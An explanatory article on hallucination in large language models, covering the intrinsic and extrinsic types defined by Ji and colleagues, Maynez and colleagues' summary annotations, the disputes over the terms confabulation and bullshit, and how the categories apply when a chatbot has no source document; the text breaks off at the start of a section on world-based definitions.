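# Hallucination in large language models: intrinsic and extrinsic types, and why low temperature does not remove it

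## What counts as a hallucination, and how a model produces text

A large language model is a program, trained on an enormous body of writing, that continues a text with words that could plausibly come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini compose their replies this way, by continuing from what the user has typed. Most of these replies read well and many are correct, but some are what researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination is fluent output containing a claim that its reference does not support, where the reference is whatever the output is checked against. Much of the confusion around the word comes from people using different references without saying so.

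*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answers that Haruki Murakami won for masterful novels exploring alienation and surrealism, but the winner was Jon Fosse. Murakami does write novels on those themes, and a prize citation might well be worded that way. The answer therefore combines a false claim with a true one, and a reader cannot tell from the wording which is which. The user supplied only the question, so the model had no source text to misread.

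### From tokens to a completion

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Dog" is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and for any stretch of text it computes the probability that each one comes next. After "the tail that wags the", the token "dog" gets a high probability, but other tokens get some too. The MIT Press Reader's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* uses this phrase to point out that there is not always one right continuation.

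A separate rule then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, which is greedy decoding, or it can draw at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often; a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top of the list. The program appends the chosen token to the text, computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text, picks again, and carries on until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The text it has added is the completion. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the completion, the probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

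$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. Suppose the text so far is "The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to", and the model gives "Jon" a probability of 0.40 and "Haruki" 0.35, with the rest spread over other names. If a random draw picks "Haruki", the model might then give "Murakami" a probability of 0.99, so the completion "Haruki Murakami" has an overall probability of about 0.35. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first step. The high probability at the second step reflects how predictably "Murakami" follows "Haruki", not how likely Murakami is to have won the prize.

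No step in this loop looks anything up. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater stress in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that nothing about the process checks whether the text is true. Many products now run a web search first and paste the results into the prompt, which gives the model better text to continue but leaves the loop unchanged. The loop would have produced "Jon Fosse" in exactly the same way as it produced "Haruki Murakami". Finding a hallucination therefore requires comparing the output with something outside it, because no unusual step in the procedure marks the error.

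### The source, the training data and the world

A model's output is faithful if it agrees with the source, which is the text or data that the model receives and is meant to rely on, such as an article to summarise, a sentence to translate or a table to put into words. The output is factual if it agrees with the world.

A reply can easily be factual without being faithful to the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is factual but unfaithful. They suggest that a researcher who works on summarisation might well call this a hallucination, while one who works on open question answering might not, and neither would be mistaken. To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues ask test designers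 to state a "conflict policy", a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

The training data are the least familiar of the three references. They differ from the world because they include false statements and end at some date, and from a source because the user never sees them. They are also the hardest to check against, since they run to billions of pages and developers seldom publish them.

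### The definition in Ji et al. and what came after it

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and later surveys build on this definition. Ji and colleagues consider it the most inclusive and standard wording, and they treat faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. Some earlier papers used "factuality" to mean agreement with world knowledge, while others used it to mean agreement with the source, which is the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues sensibly choose world knowledge, because otherwise there would be no word for what is right about the reply on Holmes's address.

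If hallucination is defined relative to the source, even accurate output can count as hallucination. Language models can sometimes reproduce a real person's telephone number or email address from their training data. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the details do not appear in the source, even if the model copied them correctly.

Few people would use the word that way today. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as content that is fluent and syntactically correct but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Under this definition, text is checked against facts about the world rather than against a source. Liu and colleagues observe that many current papers go further and use the word for any fluent content that is factually wrong, often without specifying whose record of the facts they mean.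 This is also roughly the everyday sense, and it suits a chatbot that answers from its training alone. Researchers have since written separate definitions for such chatbots.

### Which parts of the notion are necessary

All these definitions describe fluent text that makes a checkable but unsupported claim. These three features are not equally important.

Ji and colleagues describe hallucinated text as giving an impression of fluency and naturalness, although the word "nonsensical" in their definition seems to include garbled text too. Their survey has a separate term, degeneration, for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. The distinction is worth keeping because garbled text is easy to spot. Alansari and Luqman note that older models, which predicted each word from only the few before it, often produced obvious nonsense, so their errors were easy to catch. A garbled sentence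 can also make a false claim, but that is not what people usually mean when they worry about hallucination.

A hallucination always involves a checkable claim. Liu and colleagues split an output into its smallest factual assertions and judge each one separately. A greeting contains no such assertions, so it can't be a hallucination. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that nobody could fulfil, and found two that used their whole output allowance on preliminary reasoning and never produced an answer. This is a failure but not a hallucination, because a missing answer contains no claim to check.

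Hedged statements are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues would judge "X is 70% likely to be true" but not "X is likely true", which is too vague to refute. (Strictly, refuting even the 70% claim would take a long run of such statements.) *Refusing the Impossible* counts a response as a hallucination even if the model warns that something is wrong with the request before writing the impossible code. This is reasonable, since the user still ends up with code that cannot do what it is supposed to do. Such responses made up 4% of the hallucinations of the two oldest models and 29% of those of the three models that hallucinated least. Across all 17 models the trend is weaker and could be due to chance (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.06). In every model, the most common form of hallucination was fabrication with no warning.

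The definitions disagree most about missing support, since a claim can be unsupported without being false. Ji and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if the source does not support it. They call the claim intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it only goes beyond it. Liu and colleagues require the claim to be false according to the chosen reference, so a claim of unknown status does not automatically count.

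An example from Liu and colleagues suggests that a definition requiring a hallucination to be false is too narrow. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that it lies on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital and its location as false but the population as unknown, since no document gives a figure for it. Yet the population is as unsupported as the capital. Most readers would call all three claims invented, and a definition based on "unsupported" covers them all. This broader definition also covers additions that happen to be true and useful, which seems acceptable as long as nobody then reads every hallucination as an error of fact.

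### Near neighbours

Variations on the Nobel question help separate hallucination from things that resemble it. For example, a model's training data might end in September 2023, a few weeks before the Swedish Academy announced that year's prize.

Suppose someone asks this model in 2024 for the most recent Nobel laureate in literature, and it names Annie Ernaux, who won in 2022. The answer is outdated because the prize has been awarded again since, though the training data fully support it. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the reference it is checked against, and not everyone separates outdated answers from hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats wrong answers that models give because they lack information from after their cut-off date as a leading case of one type of hallucination. The distinction is still useful in practice, because newer data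 or a web search would correct the Ernaux answer, while the Murakami answer was never true.

If the same model is asked who won in 2023, it might produce "Jon Fosse", a writer whom critics had tipped for years. The answer is true, but the model has no grounds for it because its training data end before the Academy announced the winner. This lucky guess is therefore a hallucination when judged against the training data. An accuracy test will score it as correct, so a count of false answers understates how often a model makes unsupported claims.

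If a newspaper wrongly reported a win for Murakami and a user asks for a summary of the article, a summary that names Murakami is faithful to the article but not factual. It is not a hallucination by Ji and colleagues' definition, but it is by the everyday one. The everyday definition seems unfair here, because the newspaper made the error, and a summary that silently replaced Murakami with Fosse would misreport the article.

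Fiction written on request is not hallucination, because it makes no claim to be fact. A short story in which Murakami wins the Nobel Prize, for example, makes no claim about who actually won. Alansari and Luqman distinguish creativity from hallucination by purpose. They describe creativity as deliberate and directed at a goal, and hallucination as usually unintended by the designer or the user. They acknowledge a grey area in brainstorming, where people may welcome an idea because nothing yet supports it.

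Finally, a lie requires a speaker who says something they believe is false in order to mislead. Suppose a prankster knows that Fosse won but instructs a chatbot to insist that Murakami did. The output could match the opening example word for word, but the falsehood would come from the instructions, and the prankster would be the one deceiving. Whether a model itself could lie depends on whether it has anything like beliefs and intentions. Philosophers dispute whether it does, and we can't tell from the text of an answer.

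### How the word travelled

Accounts of the term usually begin in computer vision, where it described something desirable. Mjolsness (1985), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, wanted a network that would clean up noisy fingerprints, and began with one that could generate fingerprint-like patterns from random input. That generating stage was the "hallucination". Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged photographs of faces, getting 16 to 64 times as many pixels from as few as two or three images. The method was designed to produce these extra pixels, which no camera had recorded and which the report described as "in effect, hallucinated".

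The negative sense is older, at least for text. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, found a 1982 technical report by John Tait on FRUMP, a program that parsed news stories. Tait complained of a "hallucination of matches", in which the program found the text it expected in a story, whatever the story actually said. He added that it would probably be better for such a system to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. Pearson concludes that computer scientists coined the word several times, and that its uses for images and for text have separate histories.

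Machine translation research shaped the modern use of "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) quotes a 2017 paper on translation systems whose output was often "quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". In 2018, researchers at Google and elsewhere showed that a small change to an input sentence could cause such output. Translation researchers still reserve the word for severe cases. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) singles out "detached" hallucinations, which have no connection to the source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) places hallucination at the extreme end of translation errors and finds it hard to observe on clean input.

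Summarisation research set a much lower threshold for hallucination than translation research had. From about 2020, any phrase that the source document did not support could count, even a true one. Hallucination rates from translation and summarisation papers therefore measure different things, and the translation rates will tend to look lower for reasons that have little to do with the models.

Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. By October 2023, their search of fourteen databases had found 333 papers that gave or borrowed a definition. The papers did not agree on one, and some definitions contradicted each other. By then, the term's earlier history had been largely forgotten. For example, *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an article for radiologists, repeats an attribution of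 the term to a *New York Times* column of February 2023.

### Confabulation, bullshit, or neither

Many people dislike the word "hallucination". In medicine, it means a perception without a stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing when it answers a typed question. Maleki and colleagues report that psychiatrists also object to the metaphor because it ties a software fault to schizophrenia and works against efforts to reduce the stigma of mental illness. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* argues that a term from human psychology obscures the fact that the problem is a technical flaw.

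Of the alternatives to the term "hallucination", "confabulation" fits the behaviour best. In neuropsychology it means filling a gap in memory with something made up, without intending to deceive. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows a clinical procedure for provoking it, in which people get questions they cannot answer and answer them anyway. One participant, asked about the rules for an American retirement account, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65. Every term was one that a document on retirement accounts might use. The Murakami answer likewise gives a wrong fact in vocabulary that suits the subject.

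"Confabulation" is a problematic alternative because it is also a psychiatric term. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* recounts an exchange in which a correspondent proposed the word, and the reply agreed that "hallucination" should go but objected that "confabulation" had unwanted associations of its own. The word has also started to acquire a narrower meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it only for wrong outputs that persist despite any change made when the model is answering, including changes to the prompt's wording, the random seed and the temperature. Readers now have to work out which sense a writer intends.

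Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination" for a chatbot's false answers. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, is indifferent to whether a statement is true. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. When Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, eyesight that normally tracks the world has failed, but they see no such breakdown in a chatbot's false answer. They also think that talk of hallucination misleads the public about how the technology works, encourages people to see a mind in it, and may shift blame away from those who build and use it.

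They are right that one process produces both true and false answers, but this makes their term less useful. On their account a chatbot is bullshitting even when its answer is true, so the term cannot distinguish "Jon Fosse" from "Haruki Murakami", which is the distinction researchers need a word for. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for memorable concepts that pick out specific kinds of faulty output, rather than a blanket moral judgement. The premise that models are indifferent to truth is also open to some doubt, because developers now train them further by rewarding correct answers to questions with known solutions. This adds no truth check to the generation loop, but it makes that description of the design less apt than it would be for a model trained only to imitate text.

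Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong comparison. Maleki and colleagues prefer the term "fact fabrication", which at least does not imply a medical diagnosis.

In *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, Glassner expects professionals to reply that the metaphor does no harm if "hallucination" has a narrow technical definition, but does not accept this defence. Many technical terms are dead metaphors, and nobody thinks a computer virus is a biological one. The reply is a good answer to the concern about confusion among researchers, provided they define the term, which the 333 papers suggest they do inconsistently. It does not answer the complaint about stigma, because no definition changes what the word means to a patient. "Hallucination"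 stays in use mostly because the research literature, the benchmarks and the public already use it, and a writer who names the reference each time can use it without misleading anyone about the facts.

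## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in the survey by Ji et al.

Ji and colleagues, whose survey appeared in its journal version in March 2023, define an intrinsic hallucination as output that "contradicts the source content". They define an extrinsic hallucination as output that "cannot be verified from the source content", meaning that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In October 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* still described this pair as the foundational taxonomy.

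Their main example is a short news text for a model to summarise. According to the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists first had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and run successful clinical trials. In the text's account of COVID-19, scientists think a vaccine is unlikely within the year, although trials have already started.

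A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because the source text gives a different year for the first approval. A summary that says the FDA rejected the vaccine also contains one. A summary that adds "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the text mentions trials but not where they are taking place, so the claim can't be confirmed or ruled out from the text alone. The claim was true, since a Chinese vaccine entered human trials in March 2020.

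An intrinsic hallucination can also be true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine summaries labelled by people, gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says water has a smell. A model that calls water odourless contradicts the passage, but its statement is correct.

### The source in different tasks

Ji and colleagues apply the same definitions to tasks in which the source is not an article. In a hotel-booking system, for example, the model may have to write a sentence from a record that gives only the hotel's name, Pickwick Hotel, and its price range, moderate. If the sentence puts the hotel in a high price range, the hallucination is intrinsic. If it puts the hotel in San Diego, the hallucination is extrinsic because the record has no field for location, though the hotel might well be there.

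In their basketball example, the source is a table of results that gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. A match report that gives their record as 18–4 contradicts the table. A report that Houston has won six of its last seven games goes beyond the table, which holds season totals but not the order of the results. A sports journalist could look up the order, but a model that has only the table has no basis for the claim.

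In the survey's translation example, the source is a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". The intrinsic hallucination is "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore", and in the extrinsic one Michael goes happily and with a friend. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) had used a similar example in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, where they point out that the two types are not mutually exclusive. A translation is supposed to convey what the original expresses and add nothing, so "happily" is an error even if Michael was happy.

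For a chatbot, the source is the conversation so far, plus any reference text the developers supply. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and in descriptions of tables. They tolerate more in open-ended conversation, where a reply should be engaging as well as faithful. The same added fact can therefore be a fault in a summary but welcome in a conversation, although it counts as extrinsic hallucination in both.

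### Three verdicts

The division matches an older task called natural language inference, in which a person or program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they are related. *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023) describes the three possible verdicts: entailment if the hypothesis follows logically from the premise, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if more information is needed to decide.

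To apply this to hallucination, one takes the source as the premise and a claim from the output as the hypothesis. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write such relations in logical notation. If $D$ is the source document and $s$ the claim, $D \vDash s$ means that $s$ must be true if everything in $D$ is. The categories of Ji and colleagues then become:

$$
\begin{aligned}
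\text{faithful:} &\quad D \vDash s\\
\text{intrinsic:} &\quad D \vDash \neg s\\
\text{extrinsic:} &\quad D \nvDash s \ \text{ and } \ D \nvDash \neg s
\end{aligned}
$$

Every claim falls into exactly one category, provided the source does not contradict itself, because a self-contradictory source entails every claim and its denial. Ding et al. and Bao et al. both removed self-contradictory documents from their data.

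Suppose a model summarises the Ebola text in five claims: "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, three years after the 2014 outbreak. The vaccine takes a single injection. China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and scientists expect one to be ready this year."

| Claim | What the source has on it | Verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 | Approval in 2019 | Entailed | Faithful |
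| The approval came three years after the 2014 outbreak | Five years | Contradicted | Intrinsic |
| The Ebola vaccine takes a single injection | Nothing | Neutral | Extrinsic |
| China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | Trials have started; no country given | Neutral | Extrinsic |
| Scientists expect a COVID-19 vaccine this year | Scientists think it unlikely | Contradicted | Intrinsic |

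The first sentence of this summary contains both a faithful claim and an intrinsic hallucination, so labelling the whole sentence as hallucinated would mark the faithful claim as wrong too. Both extrinsic claims happen to be true, since the vaccine that the FDA approved in 2019 requires only one dose. A person can fill in such a table in a few minutes, but programs are worse at it. Ji and colleagues note that automatic measures for summaries usually give one score for both types because they are hard to tell apart.

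### The BBC summaries of Maynez et al.

The survey's division follows earlier work, including *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Ji and colleagues classify a claim by whether the source contradicts it, but Maynez and colleagues use the same two terms to classify it by where its material came from. In the earlier paper, a hallucination is intrinsic if the model misused material from the document, and extrinsic if the model added something the document does not contain.

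Maynez and colleagues illustrate this with an article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but Khan was the Labour candidate, so the hallucination is intrinsic because the system combined information from the article incorrectly. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith". They count "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article.

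Under the definitions of Ji and colleagues, "Nigel" would be intrinsic, since the article gives Goldsmith's first name as Zac. Conversely, their main example of an intrinsic hallucination, the wrong approval date, looks extrinsic by the older test because the Ebola text doesn't mention 2021.

Some of the survey's examples also seem to follow the older test. In one, a chatbot has a text about four tennis players, including Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and replies that it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. The survey labels this intrinsic. The reply doesn't strictly contradict the text, which doesn't rule out a player called Roger Nadal, but the model has plainly mixed up two names from its source. Similarly, "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" could be true alongside "Michael went to the bookstore", and it conflicts with the source only if read as a translation of the Chinese sentence.

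The difference affects how to read Maynez and colleagues' figures, because some of their extrinsic cases would be intrinsic under the survey's definition. They sampled 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset, which pairs each article with a one-sentence introduction written by its journalist. They took one summary of each article from each of four systems and added the journalist's sentence, making 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, marked any words that the article did not support, and labelled each marked stretch intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as containing a type only if all three annotators had given that label to the same word. Agreement on the labels was substantial, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

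| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Extrinsic, but summary true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not assessed |

Each percentage is a share of the 500 summaries by the writer in that row. By this measure, the journalists in the last row hallucinated about as often as the machines, because a BBC introduction routinely contains a name, date or title that the rest of the article leaves out. Systems trained to imitate those introductions learned to add such details too. However, the machines' rates of intrinsic hallucination are more than twice as high as the journalists'.

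In a second round, the annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the machine summaries with hallucinations were true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. This is correct for the four systems combined, since dividing the last column of the table by the extrinsic column gives about 6% true. For BertS2S, the only one of the four that started from a model pretrained on a large body of other text, about 10% were true.

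The annotators judged whole summaries, and a summary counted as true only if all three said so. These figures therefore do not give the share of extrinsic claims that were true, although people often read them that way. For example, Maynez and colleagues describe a summary by a fifth system, which they left out of the human evaluation. The summary correctly supplied the year 2016 for the London election but also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. Under their rules, the whole summary would count as false despite the correct year.

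Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted smaller units and got a very different result. They took 800 summaries of XSum articles by BART, another pretrained system, and checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items one at a time. Of these, 441 were extrinsic and true, 421 were extrinsic and either false or impossible to confirm online, and 55 were intrinsic. About 51% of the extrinsic items were therefore true. Some of the gap between the two studies' figures, 6% and 51%, must come from the unit of counting, and some may come from a better model, but the studies do not show how much.

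### Hard cases

A claim can follow from the source without appearing in it. Maynez and colleagues say that paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document are not hallucinations. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article on athletics reports that the city of Eugene won the right to host the 2021 world championships without a bidding process, and that Osaka had done the same for 2007. A summary adds that Eugene was not the first city chosen this way. The article doesn't say so, but the claim is faithful because it follows in one step from the article alone.

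The difficulty starts when the step needs a fact from outside. Another article in the same collection reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus put on a green jacket for the sixth time in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Anyone who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket will find this fully supported, and anyone who doesn't will find no mention of the Masters at all. Ding and colleagues put such claims in a separate class, for which the document $D$ is not enough but the document together with world knowledge $E$ is:

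$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad (E \cup D) \vDash s$$

The claim is extrinsic by the survey's definition, since the article alone does not settle it. Ding and colleagues try to keep the distinction clear by excluding knowledge of language from $E$. It is not clear that this works, because to a golf fan "wearing the green jacket" means winning the Masters, just as "taking the throne" means becoming king.

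Maynez and colleagues describe a similar case that their own test handles less well. An article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of President of the United States, and a journalist who knows the connection writes "President Obama". Most readers would not call this a hallucination, but Maynez and colleagues class it as intrinsic because both terms come from the article. Under the survey's definition it would be extrinsic, because nothing in the article contradicts it.

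Opinions also fit the categories awkwardly. Read literally, the survey's definition makes an opinion extrinsic whenever the source does not contain it. But a chatbot that tells a user "I like Djokovic" is hardly making a claim that a text about tennis could confirm or refute. Ding and colleagues do not score sentences with no factual content, which seems right for a chatbot's pleasantries. Readers, however, take the opinions in a summary to be the article's. If a summary of the Ebola text called the approval "long overdue", it would in effect attribute that view to the text, and anyone could check that the text does not express it. Similarly, "happily" in the translation example attributes to Michael a feeling that the original does not mention.

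Sometimes only part of a sentence contradicts the source. One summary in the collection says that a coming fight will be Conor McGregor's eighth defence of the title and that the two fighters have a contentious relationship. The eighth defence was José Aldo's, but the article does report McGregor questioning Aldo's motivation. Ding and colleagues label the whole sentence as contradicting the article, and Bao and colleagues also count a statement as intrinsic if the passage contradicts it "either in part or in whole". If the sentence is split into two claims, each can be labelled separately.

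Splitting does not help when a claim conflicts with only part of the source. In another article, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave Turkish airspace, while Russia says the shooting took place in Syrian airspace. A summary that states as fact that the jet was over Syria agrees with Russia's account and conflicts with Turkey's. Ding and colleagues allow a summary to state the content of a quotation as fact if the document names the speaker, by analogy with citations in academic papers. In a dispute like this one, that rule would support both countries' versions. It is better here to read the article more strictly, as establishing only what each country said. Under that reading, "Russia says the jet was over Syria" is faithful, and the same claim without "Russia says" is extrinsic.

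Ji and colleagues use one last example to argue that inference verdicts and faithfulness labels do not always match. The premise is "Putin is president" and the hypothesis is "Putin is U.S. president". They say that the verdict could be either neutral or entailed, but that the claim is a hallucination in terms of faithfulness because the source does not contain "U.S.". Entailed is hard to defend, since a man can be president of another country. An annotator might choose it by assuming a default country, but that is a mistake about entailment. The correct verdict is neutral, which matches the label of extrinsic hallucination. The claim is also false, but a reader can only see that by knowing that Putin is president of Russia, which the premise does not mention.

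Automatic classifiers can make the same mistake as in this example. Maynez and colleagues ran one on their summaries, and it classified 20.0% of the journalists' sentences as contradicting their articles, although human annotators had found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4%. The two tests are not identical, and the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than on long articles. Its results still correlated much better with human judgements of faithfulness (0.43) than measures based on word overlap did (at most 0.20).

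### Whether a true addition is a hallucination

Many people find it odd to call a correct and useful detail a hallucination. Cao and colleagues illustrate this objection with an article about European asylum policy that refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are extrinsic because they are not in the article, but they are correct and help a reader who has not been following the story. Maynez and colleagues similarly argue that a good summary often draws on background knowledge, as when a sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and that hallucinations are acceptable if they produce better summaries that are factual.

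Doctors' writing supports the objection. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical students marked unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. Such statements are common in practice and usually should not count as errors, because a doctor may know something about a patient that nobody wrote down or that is in a part of the file not used as the source.

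Ji and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an extrinsic hallucination "is not always erroneous" and can make a text more informative, but that most researchers still treat such additions with caution because a claim that nobody can verify from the source may be factually wrong. Later papers do not always include this qualification. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) sums up the survey's extrinsic category as "unverifiable fabrications", which does not fit the Juncker example because the added title was correct.

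The strength of the reply depends on whether the reader can check the added details. Someone who has only the article cannot tell Juncker's real title from an invented one. If about half of the added details are false or impossible to confirm, as in the BART summaries, trusting them all would be reckless. But a claim that can't be verified from the source may be easy to verify elsewhere, and Juncker's title takes one search. The reply is therefore a good reason to mark additions or give a reference for them, but a weaker reason to remove them, except where a reader will act on the text without any chance to check it.

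The risk also changes as models improve. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by older models and by several that were recent in 2025. About 9% of the sentences were correct but needed outside knowledge, while 12% were fabricated, meaning that neither the document nor outside knowledge supported them. For OpenAI's GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful, but 16% either needed outside knowledge or had more than one reading. Few sentences overall were ambiguous, so most of GPT-5's departures from its sources were probably correct. These rates probably do not hold for ordinary articles, because the documents come from a set that Bao and colleagues chose because automatic detectors disagreed about the summaries.

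One way to meet the objection is to change the definition. Bao and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are also not factual, and call an addition "benign" if it is a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. This fits ordinary usage better, but it makes labelling harder, because annotators must judge what is true in the world and what a reader would welcome, as well as what the passage says. Their annotators, most of whom were experts, agreed fairly well on summaries that were either clean or clearly bad (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement fell to 0.58 when benign and doubtful cases were included.

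A tidier solution is to keep the survey's definition and record separately whether the unsupported material is true. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) does this for news summaries. Annotators first decide whether the article entails the summary. If it does not, they consult Wikipedia and label the unsupported material factual, outdated or non-verifiable. A politician's previous job would be outdated, and the current job would be factual. Both additions are still extrinsic, but they don't have to be treated as equally bad.

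### World knowledge as the source

Ji and colleagues apply their own definitions less carefully to question answering. In comparing the tasks, they say that research on systems that write out answers deals mainly with intrinsic hallucination, "where the source is the world knowledge". They correctly add that this research was at an early stage and had no standard definition, but they do not follow up the consequences of treating world knowledge as the source.

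If we treat the world as the source, every factual error contradicts it and is therefore intrinsic. A true addition is no longer a hallucination, because the world supports it. Only claims whose truth nobody can establish remain extrinsic. This also removes the distinction between faithfulness and factuality that Ji and colleagues draw elsewhere in the survey.

Their question-answering examples do not follow the rule either. One system describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 stock indexes. According to Wikipedia it covers 30 companies, and Ji and colleagues label the answer intrinsic. Another system gives a politician who acts deceitfully to gain power as an example of a Sadducee. They label this answer extrinsic because it cannot be verified from the source documents. In both cases the source is a set of Wikipedia pages, not the world. If the source were the world, the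 second answer would have to be intrinsic, because the Sadducees were in fact a Jewish sect in the Second Temple period.

The label for the false answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature also depends on what counts as the source. If the source is the user's question, the answer is extrinsic, since the question neither supports Murakami nor rules him out. If the source is world knowledge or a web page that names Jon Fosse as the winner, the answer is intrinsic because the source contradicts it.

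Ji and colleagues could treat this as a side issue because most of the systems they surveyed had a document or a table to work from. Chatbots often have only a question, and HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark described in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), redefined extrinsic hallucination in terms of the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also defines it as text inconsistent with the training data, but still uses the older example of the claim about Chinese COVID-19 trials. A model trained after 2020 would have plenty of support for that claim in its training data.

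## What the two types mean when there is no source document

A user who asks a chatbot "When was the latest Summer Olympics?" gives it no source document. Only the question itself could serve as the source, and it neither supports nor contradicts any particular date. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, any date the chatbot gives is therefore an extrinsic hallucination, even if it is correct. Intrinsic hallucination almost disappears, because the reply can contradict only what the question takes for granted. If the user asks "Who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal?", a reply that calls Afonso a king of Spain contradicts the question, but one that merely names the wrong mother does not.

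The two definitions can still be applied to the answer to a question with no source document, but they no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The obvious fix is to check the answer against something other than the question, but researchers disagree about what that should be.

### Checking the answer against the world

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) replaces the intrinsic and extrinsic types with "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". A factuality hallucination is a claim that conflicts with facts about the world or that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or that contradicts itself.

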